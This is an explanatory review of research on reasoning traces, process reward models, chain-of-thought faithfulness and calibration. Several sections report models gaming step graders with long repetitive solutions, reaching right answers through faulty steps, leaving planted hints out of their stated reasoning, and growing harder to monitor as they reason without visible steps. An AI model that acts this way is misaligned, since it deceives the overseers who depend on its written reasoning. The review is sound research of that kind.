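On MATH, Llama scored 19% after training on human solutions and 23% after training on correct traces it had written itself. Those traces can't have contained methods from a better model, so the higher score supports the explanation quite well.

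Each score is the best that the model reached at any point in training, so all of them are inflated. But when Chandra and colleagues repeated the Gemma experiment on MATH five times, the order held, with averages of 16.2%, 22.3% and 18.3%. The human solutions were also a weak baseline. Without any training, Gemma scored 17% on MATH and Llama 19% when given four worked examples in the prompt. For a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already much better at mathematics, no model-written traces worked better than the human solutions.

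Traces with wrong answers can help because much of the reasoning in them is sound. In one problem, a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. There are 9 ways to do this. In one trace, Gemma counted some selections more than once, missed others, and reached 9 by luck. In another, it divided the problem into the right three cases but miscounted two of them and answered 15. A filter that checks only answers would keep the first trace and discard the second, which has the better method.

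To measure closeness, the researchers used the training penalty before any fine-tuning had taken place. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH it averaged 0.86 per token on human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's correct traces. Converting these to probabilities gives:

e^(−0.86) ≈ 0.42 and e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.57

So the small model typically gave the next token a probability of 42% in a human solution and 57% in a model-written one.

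A paraphrasing experiment tested the explanation more directly. Gemma-2-27B-IT reworded the human solutions but kept their logical steps. One human solution begins "The probability that P lies within one unit", and its paraphrase begins "To figure out the probability". Both then divide the area of a circle by the area of a square. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, higher than any other training data did.

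The paraphrases kept the original steps, so they can't have restored any thoughts that the human writers left out. Some of the disadvantage of human solutions must therefore come from how they are written. It is less clear that closeness explains this. Paraphrasing made the text only slightly more predictable to the model, lowering its perplexity by 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems a small change for a gain of seven points. The paraphrase printed in the paper also ends with a standard line stating the final answer, which the human original lacks, so some of the gain may come from a consistent format.

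Closeness alone is not enough. The researchers had Gemma write solutions that were wrong from start to finish, including one that multiplies a ratio of lemons to lemonade by the square root of the number of lemons. The small model predicted these solutions about as easily as it predicted good traces, but training only on them cut its score on MATH to 8%.

The main limit of *Shape of Thought* for anyone thinking of recording people is that the human solutions in MATH and GSM8K are themselves finished text. The solution about the circle contains no failed attempt, and its author probably didn't mean it as a record of thinking. The study shows that a model's step-by-step reasoning can teach more than polished human answers, which advocates of process records would expect. It did not test think-aloud transcripts, but if its explanation is right, raw transcripts may be even harder for a model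 to learn from than polished answers, because they are full of fragments that a model would rarely write.

### How human and model reasoning differ

In December 2024, Simonds, Lau and Bandi wrote in *REL* that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved problems in a "distinctly human-like manner", because it brainstormed, tested hypotheses and checked results.

A later comparison found the same elements of reasoning in human and model traces, but in different proportions. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, listed 28 such elements from cognitive science, including backtracking, checking a step and judging one's own knowledge. They collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud about 30 problems that needed no expertise, and 450 traces from 15 models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets.

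Every element that appeared in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' traces. After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. Step-by-step organisation was 67% more common. Awareness of one's circumstances was 22% more common in the human transcripts, and awareness of one's own abilities and knowledge was 8% more common.

One problem describes a friend who takes a day or two to answer messages but is warm in person. A participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. The participant wrote 285 words and explained why the slow replies hurt by saying that "timely texting is important to me". The model wrote 744 words, broke the situation into parts and referred to what "the user described".

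The differences were larger when the answer was wrong. Logical coherence, scored from 0 to 2, fell from 1.81 for right answers to 1.02 for wrong ones in human transcripts, but by only 0.18 in model traces. People who answered wrong also spent more of their time on remarks about themselves, such as "I am not good at this type of problems", while models that answered wrong checked their steps less. A wrong human transcript therefore often contains signs of trouble that a wrong model trace lacks.

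The difference between speech and writing may explain some of this. Spoken sentences tend to look disjointed on the page, and a language model labelling them may score them as less coherent. Li and colleagues, citing Ericsson and Simon, also point out that people leave practised steps unsaid, so the transcripts probably understate how much reasoning the speakers did.

GPT-4.1 wrote too much and too smoothly when prompted to imitate chemistry students. When Borchers and colleagues gave it more information, including the problem and the tutoring program's feedback, its imitations became slightly closer in meaning to what the students had said, but they followed even more smoothly from the previous remark.

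They also asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that the student would get the next step right. Students succeeded about 36% of the time. The model's average estimate was 69% given only the student's last remark and 83% given the fuller context. Its estimates were also barely better than chance at separating the steps students got right from those they got wrong. A tutoring program that relied on these estimates would tend to withdraw help too early.

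### What distillation passes on

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on other models' traces mostly learn ways of working. The researchers had Qwen3-4B solve 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then trained one group of models on the 22,222 right solutions and another on the 25,778 wrong ones. On other mathematics tests, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones.

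The models trained on wrong solutions even improved on the problems in their own training data. One with 4 billion parameters went from solving about 13% of them to 35%, close to the 36% it reached when trained on correct solutions. If it had mainly memorised what it read, it should have repeated the wrong answers.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues used only problems that a model could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for one model and 643 for another. Training on many solutions to these easy problems helped about as much as training on 3,000 random problems, although it could have taught the model few new facts. They conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into long, orderly reasoning.

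Failed human attempts, such as those of the Game of 24 players who ran out of time, might therefore be worth keeping too. But in *Shape of Thought*, Gemma-2-2B solved 36% of problems in Countdown, a very similar game, after training on traces that reached the target and only 16% after training on traces that missed it. A model probably learns less from a flawed trace in a game where one wrong operation ruins the answer.

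A model can learn a teacher's ways of working without learning when to use them. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared how much models wrote on each problem with how long people took to solve it. The problems included arithmetic, syllogisms and common-sense judgements about causes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the amount a model wrote rose exactly in line with the time people took.

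| Models | Correlation with human solving times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Their counterparts without distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |

Distillation made the students better at solving the problems, but their use of effort became less like people's and less like their teacher's. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the students lengthening their answers by a factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is.

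That factor can't explain the fall in correlation, however. The researchers calculated the correlations with the logarithm of length, and if C is the length of an answer before distillation, then:

log(2.44 × C) = log 2.44 + log C

If distillation had made every answer 2.44 times as long, the students would still have scored 0.53, because multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation. They must have lengthened some answers much more than others, in a pattern that had little to do with what people find hard. The 2.44 factor comes from a measure that divides a model's average answer length by its accuracy, so it describes whole models better than single problems.

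A likely cause is the way distillation works. R1 learned partly from rewards, so its long passages of reasoning survived because they tended to lead to right answers. Its students learned to predict every token of those passages, with no signal showing which tokens had mattered. *RLKD* (2025) similarly argues that copying a teacher token by token misses the branching structure of its reasoning, and proposes rewarding the student for matching that structure instead.

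### Solving problems and modelling people

Hu and colleagues' student models became better at solving problems but less like people, so a developer has to decide which of the two matters.

Current evidence favors model-written traces for developers who want correct answers. These traces are cheap, consistent and close to what a model would write. They also don't require people to write out their reasoning, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to produce long reasoning from rewards. Human records could still be useful where no model reasons well, and having a model reword them first would probably help. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) notes that in earlier work, fine-tuning improved when the model being trained first rewrote the traces, though this may not hold for every task.

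Rewording would spoil the same records for a developer who wants to model people, for example to predict where a student will go wrong. If a model expanded a student's "Two atoms" into a complete sentence about hydrogen, the result would be easier to learn from, but it would no longer show that the student had said only two words. The variety of styles that may have hurt Du and colleagues' model would be useful here because it shows how people differ. Real records have no good substitute for this purpose, and the Pencil Code model suggests that training on them can work, since it learned to backtrack on the assignments where students did.

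Researchers could use the Game of 24 recordings to test both aims at once. They could train one copy of a model on the raw transcripts, another on reworded transcripts and a third on a model's attempts at the same problems. They could then count how many new problems each copy solved and measure how closely its attempts resembled those of players whose recordings it had never seen. The copy trained on model attempts would probably solve the most problems, and the one trained on raw transcripts would probably resemble the players most closely, but nobody has published such a comparison.

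## Whether supervising the steps makes reasoning more faithful

A model that solves more problems doesn't necessarily give a truer account of how it solved them. Some researchers hoped that process supervision would improve both the solutions and the accounts. In *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), the research organisation Ought argued that people can trust a system either because they have seen its results or because they understand how it works. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan for its deployment, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

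Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI for the same kind of reason. Results for some questions, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years, arrive too late to train on. Ought also expected systems trained on outcomes to eventually learn to game whatever measured those outcomes. Its example of an outcome-trained system was MuZero, which plays chess and Go at expert level. Training adjusts all of MuZero's parts together to win more reward, so the part that looks like a model of the game need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret.

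Ought's "human-understandable task decompositions" went further than rewarding good sentences by dividing a task among components, each trained by people on its own small job. To decide whether someone should take iron supplements, one component might search for studies, another might check whether each was a randomised trial, and another might combine those that passed. Ought conceded that training a whole system on one final measure almost always improves that measure, and that such systems had already beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language. Most later research has instead graded the steps that a single model writes in its chain of thought. This is easier, but it gives less reason to think that the model uses the written steps to reach its answer.

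### Scoring a solution step by step

A process reward model grades another model's reasoning steps. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built the best-known early one for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They asked people to mark each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering doubtful cases such as a valid step that was unlikely to help. They then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict, at the end of each step, whether the step was correct.

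The resulting public dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model. Each contained a mistake that the model had missed, so labelling these solutions taught it more than labelling ones with obvious mistakes would have.

One problem is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The answer is 14. The table compares two solutions, with probabilities from a process reward model. Both the solutions and the probabilities are invented.

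| Step | Sound solution | Probability that the step is correct | Flawed solution | Probability that the step is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fraction is x/(3x − 7) | 0.98 | The fraction is x/(3x − 7) | 0.98 |
| 2 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.96 | 5x = 6x + 14 | 0.05 |
| 4 | x = 14 | 0.97 | x = 14 | 0.30 |

The flawed solution gets a sign wrong in step 3 and another in step 4, and the two errors cancel. Outcome supervision gives both solutions full marks. The process reward model multiplies the probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is correct:

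Sound solution: 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89

Flawed solution: 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.01

A developer can use these scores as rewards in training, or have a model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues used them only to choose among solutions. Their process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exams in mathematics and science, with 100 attempts per question, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions.

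In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped that the method would prove "both more performant and more aligned" than outcome supervision, but said it was unknown whether the results would hold outside mathematics. Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a better grader. They did not use the grader's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are not evidence that grading changes how a model reasons.

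### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had already trained models both ways at DeepMind. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school word problems of GSM8K. They also had people look for wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen from 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
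|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of people's worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of people's worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Uesato and colleagues count imitating worked solutions as a process-based method, although it doesn't involve grading the model's own steps. Process-based training and training that rewarded only answers led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models trained the second way more often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied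 by two and correctly answered 12.

The people checking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both checkers saw it, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. For imitation, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the gap between the first two rows is less certain than it looks.

Step labels were also not essential. The reward model trained only on outcomes agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. When Uesato and colleagues used its scores to train a model that had seen five worked solutions, the share of right answers whose solutions contained a wrong step fell to 5.5%. Fan and colleagues' later judges fit the same pattern, as they learned to locate errors from verdicts alone. Uesato and colleagues warned that their result might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning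 seldom leads to a right answer.

### Valid, consistent and faithful

The checkers measured validity, which is whether each step follows correctly from the problem and the earlier steps. A chain can be valid without being faithful if the model could already produce the answer and never used the steps. It can also be faithful but wrong if the model makes a sign error, writes it down and relies on it.

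A chain of reasoning is consistent with an answer if it supports that answer, even if the reasoning is bad. A careful reader can check validity and consistency from the text, but faithfulness also depends on the computation that produced the text.

A process reward model, like the reader, has access only to the written steps. Suppose two models write identical solutions, but one works out its answer from the written steps while the other settled on its answer before writing the first line. Both get the same reward, so grading the steps can't directly favour the faithful model. It might still help indirectly, for instance by teaching a model to work through problems it can't solve any other way. To find out, researchers have to test faithfulness separately, because an explanation can sound sensible without being faithful, as those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

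### Altering the chain

One way to test faithfulness is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023).

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% partway through the chain of reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and changed its answer to 4.67%, so it was evidently using what it had written.

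They also cut chains short after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. If the answer is the same after no sentences as after all of them, the chain probably didn't determine it. Reliance on the chain varied widely by task. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy school science questions, where accuracy was 96% with or without it.

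A model's answers can depend on its reasoning chains even when the chains barely improve accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, this dependence was stronger than on any other question set except algebra, yet the chains raised accuracy by only about one point.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a long chain comes from the extra computation it allows rather than from its words. They replaced the chain with a row of dots, which gave no gain in accuracy. To test whether the exact wording carried hidden information useful to the model, they had another model paraphrase the chains, and accuracy barely changed.

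Larger models relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. A model that can already do a sum in one go has little need for the steps it writes, and in addition problems the chain also had less effect when the sums were easier or the model was larger.

Lanham and colleagues concede that nobody could independently observe the model's real reasoning and compare it with the chain of thought. Their tests can rule out one kind of faithfulness by showing that the chain made no difference to the answer, but a chain that affects the answer could still omit something important.

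### Planting a hint

The other main test checks for that kind of omission. Researchers ask the model a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer from the one it gave, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly influenced it. The chain passes if it mentions the hint. The design resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, with the hint in place of the stockings' position.

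Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The chains often left out hints that had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test on three small models with three kinds of hint in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. At least 80% of the chains failed in every combination of model, hint and question set. Nearly all failed when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting, for example as black squares beside the suggested option.

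Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing this test often means a chain is incomplete rather than false. When they replaced each failed chain with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% in one, so those chains had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through a chain that never refers to it. For example, if the hint points to B, the chain might focus on facts that favour B.

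They also generated many chains for each question and counted how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model came close to 90% in 16 attempts. I find this less reassuring than Zaman and Srivastava do. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts, the chance that at least one attempt in 16 does so is:

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A person who asks a question usually reads one chain, which in this example would leave out the hint 87% of the time. Extra attempts hardly helped for the hints in the formatting.

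### Learning from perfect steps

If step-by-step training makes a model's reasoning reliable, the effect should be clearest when every training example is correct and a program can check every step the model writes. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (September 2026) tested this case in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models from scratch on error-free solutions with up to 15 operations, using the same family of computer-generated arithmetic problems in which Ye, Xu and colleagues had planted mistakes.

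| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid chain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (the hardest seen in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

A right answer nearly always came with a valid chain on familiar problems, but much less reliably on longer ones, even though the model had never seen a bad step. Just over half of the invalid chains on 23-operation problems contained no faulty arithmetic or undefined symbols, so a reader would have noticed the fault only by comparing each step with the problem.

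The checker is strict, however. One problem states that each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh. The checker rejects a solution that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands, even though the total is right. A teacher might accept that step, since the two numbers are equal. Nearly half of the invalid chains at 23 operations failed because the checker couldn't parse them.

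Two other experiments are harder to dismiss. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions in which the first few sentences were scrambled into a meaningless block. None of the chains it wrote was valid, but it answered 60.1% of the 23-operation problems correctly, about as many as the model trained on clean solutions. A model trained to answer without any chain got 17.7% right, so the partly unreadable chains did help the model answer correctly.

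Another model learned from problems paired with solutions to different problems. It answered 82% of problems in the familiar range correctly, even though its chains described quantities that weren't in the question. A model with no chain scored 88% on these problems, so the chain seems to have contributed little to the answers here.

The researchers also examined whether models calculate only the quantities a question requires, which earlier work had taken as a sign of planning. When they trained a model on solutions that calculated everything, only 40% of its chains for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the usual model. The absence of unnecessary steps may therefore reflect the training examples more than how the model chose its steps. Puduppully and colleagues measured validity throughout, and state that they did not measure faithfulness.

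### Combining rewards for steps and answers

Reward training brings the grader back in. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, start from a simple account of what goes wrong when a developer rewards only answers. Let α be the chance that a model's reasoning is valid, and ε the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is:

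α + ε(1 − α)

If α is 0.5 and ε is 0.36, the average reward is 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68, and about 26% of the rewarded solutions (0.18 out of 0.68) are flawed. Training makes those solutions more likely along with the good ones. I chose the numbers to match a real result, in which Claude judged that 26% of a Qwen model's right answers rested on flawed reasoning.

Adding the process reward model's score to the reward, the obvious remedy, lowered accuracy. The model learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of easy steps that earned high scores. Its accuracy across five mathematics tests was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% when trained with outcome rewards alone. For a small Llama model, the same change lowered accuracy from 23.6% to 15.7%.

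*Beyond Correctness* therefore uses the step scores only to decide which solutions to train on. The model writes more solutions than training will use, and the program keeps the right ones whose steps score best, along with a similar number of wrong ones. The reward still depends only on the answer. Accuracy for the Qwen model rose to 51.7%, and the share of right answers with flawed reasoning was 6%, compared with 8% under ordinary outcome rewards.

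That is a small improvement, and most of the fall from 26% seems to have come from rewarding answers, though the figures before and after training come from different problems. The filter is also rather weak. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. *Beyond Correctness* describes the audit of flawed reasoning as a measure of faithfulness, but Claude checked the text for logical and arithmetic errors, which tests validity.

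*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared the rewards more directly, in a model with only half a billion parameters. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long chains.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid chains | Difference in length from the reference solution, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
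| None | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |

In the paper's results, rewarding only steps gave the most right answers but the fewest valid chains of reasoning, perhaps because each matching step earned credit even if it contradicted the one before. Rewarding a mix of steps and answers gave the most valid chains. These results contradict the claim in the summary of the paper that rewarding steps alone produced more valid reasoning than rewarding answers alone.

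None of this is strong evidence. Palandye and colleagues checked validity on 45 questions, so 22% is 10 chains and 40% is 18, and they trained each model only once. But the result is a useful warning that rewarding good steps can make the whole chain worse. They too measured validity, and did not alter chains or plant hints.

### Rewarding agreement with the answer

Other researchers reward a model when its reasoning and its answer agree. Much of this work concerns models that reason about images and video. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training on outcomes alone made such models more accurate but made their answers agree less often with the reasoning before them.

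Its remedy is to reuse the model's chain with the answer options in a different order. If the chain concludes that the video shows a red bicycle, the model should choose the bicycle whether it is option A or option C. The reward depends on whether the model is right and whether it makes the same choice both times. Compared with outcome rewards alone, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on mathematics with images, and agreement between chain and answer recovered.

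*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about where something is and then draw a box around it. One score measures how strongly the reasoning supports the correct box, and another measures whether the model's own box is close enough. The reward is the product of the two scores, and good reasoning earns a high reward when the box is close enough but a penalty when it is in the wrong place. *CORA* (2026) also rewards agreement, and reports larger gains on visual puzzles than on a test that depends less on intermediate reasoning.

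These methods measure and improve consistency between the reasoning and the answer. Shuffling the options comes closer to testing faithfulness than reading the chain does, because it can expose a model that picks a letter regardless of what it has written. But a model that decided on the bicycle first and then wrote a supporting argument would pass every time. Rewarding agreement could even encourage this, since the model gets the same reward whether it chooses the answer before or after reasoning.

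### Making the steps necessary

A developer can also change the system so that the answer has to come from the written steps, which is closer to Ought's original proposal. Lanham and colleagues describe a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model writes a short program and a computer runs it to get the answer. Only the program produces the answer, but the model could still have guessed the answer first and written a program to match.

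Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model split each question into smaller ones and answer those. According to Lanham and colleagues, this made the final answer depend more on the reasoning, as measured by cutting chains short and adding mistakes. The change in procedure thus improved results on a test of faithfulness itself, which neither PRM800K nor the later reward experiments were designed to do. However, someone has to find a way to divide the task, and a model trained freely on outcomes may well do better without the division.

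Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can also make that reasoning less revealing, because the model may learn to write what the grader likes instead of the reasoning it uses to reach its answer.

In any case, recent models rely less on written steps. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI's Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

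One would expect this from the 2023 experiments, in which larger models relied less on their chains, but models can now solve much harder problems this way. A process reward model can grade only the steps a model writes. As pretraining improves, developers may have to choose harder and harder problems to be confident that the steps matter to the answer.

### Models trained on human records

Neither Ross and Srivastava's experiments on students' programs nor *ScholaWrite* tested faithfulness. Uesato and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions written by people, but these were finished text, and the checkers looked only for wrong steps.

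MIRI's unfinished text-adventure project would have come much closer to testing faithfulness, because it involved editing a model's thoughts to change its story. Lanham and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on chains of thought.

Truthful human records might help a model on one test of faithfulness, whether it relies on its written steps, but not on the other, whether it mentions a planted hint. Someone thinking aloud about four numbers usually goes on to use what they have just said, so a model trained on such transcripts might learn to do the same. But people rarely mention influences they haven't noticed, so a model that imitated them well could also learn to leave the hint out of its reasoning.

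## Whether training on process improves calibration

A reader who can't tell whether a chain of thought is faithful can still use the model's stated confidence if it is calibrated. Calibration is also easier to check than faithfulness, because researchers only have to compare stated confidence with results.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a confidence for each.

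| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap between confidence and share right | Squared differences, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.84 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.7² = 1.16 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.5² = 0.50 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

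(0.84 + 1.16 + 0.50) / 10 = 0.25

Expected calibration error, or calibration error for short, sorts the answers into bands of similar confidence. It then averages the gaps between confidence and share right, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14

Calibration error can mislead on its own. A second model that also gets six answers right could state 60% every time. Its calibration error would be zero, but its confidences would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. A third model might state 80% for each of its six right answers and 30% for each of its four wrong ones. Its calibration error would be 0.24, the worst of the three, even though its confidences separate right from wrong perfectly. The Brier score more sensibly ranks the third model ahead of the second, with scores of 0.06 and 0.24.

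### Settled claims and next-token probabilities

Authors usually settle or cut their doubts before they publish, so a model trained on finished text gets little practice at writing something like "I'm about 70% sure that the tunnel caused this". It may also treat a figure it has just made up as established.

But a model can sound settled and still have well-calibrated probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for why pretraining should produce them. Take all the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. Suppose the model puts 80% of its total probability on these texts, but they make up only 70% of real text. Now multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. The average training penalty changes by:

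log(0.8s + 0.2) − 0.7 log s

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so reducing s slightly lowers the penalty. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should already have done so during training, which would close the gap between the two shares. The argument covers one threshold at a time, so its conclusion is weaker than a low calibration error would be.

The evidence mostly supports this. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that pretrained models were also calibrated about the meaning of their answers, as long as they answered immediately. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer.

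Calibrated probabilities don't prevent false statements. A model that gives every date of the year an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated, but it will be wrong almost every time it names one. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A reader who is given a single date can't see how much probability the model assigned to others. The main harm from training on finished text may therefore be that models don't learn to express the uncertainty they already have.

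Later training can make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The first two had learned by predicting tokens, as a model would from either finished text or process records. But fine-tuning can also worsen calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of models, tasks and confidence measures, and fine-tuning made calibration worse in 112 and better in 104.

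### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the later overconfidence on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model maximizes its score by always guessing. Nine of ten widely used tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Rewards for right answers, like those used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, create the same incentive.

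They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. If the model is 70% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points, so it should abstain. If it is 95% sure, the expected score is half a point, so it should answer.

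*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar incentive in training by giving models some reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Reasoning at length

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that reason at length with counterparts that don't, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six collections and chose one of ten confidence bands for each answer, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration. However, the paper prints identical results for two of the six reasoning models, so one set is probably a mistake and there may be fewer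 than 36 real comparisons.

On trivia questions, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the two models got 73% and 72% right. In another pair, the reasoning model was less accurate than its counterpart, at 57% against 64%, but still had the lower calibration error.

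Yoon and colleagues removed parts of the distilled model's chains of thought one at a time to find out which parts mattered. They then asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, based on the reasoning that was left.

| Reasoning left in place | Accuracy, trivia | Calibration error, trivia | Calibration error, second set of factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.195 |
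| All but the model's assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking left only the steps that supported the answer, which made each chain resemble finished text. The model was just as accurate, but about as badly calibrated as it was with no reasoning. This is the most direct support for the idea that hiding dead ends harms calibration. However, the experiment changed the text the model saw when it answered, not the text it was trained on, and any reader given only the arguments for a conclusion would probably be too sure of it.

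Examples of reasoning also improved the calibration of models that don't normally reason at length. Putting three of the distilled model's reasoning chains in the prompt reduced one such model's calibration error on the trivia questions from 0.150 to 0.029. Making reasoning models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration.

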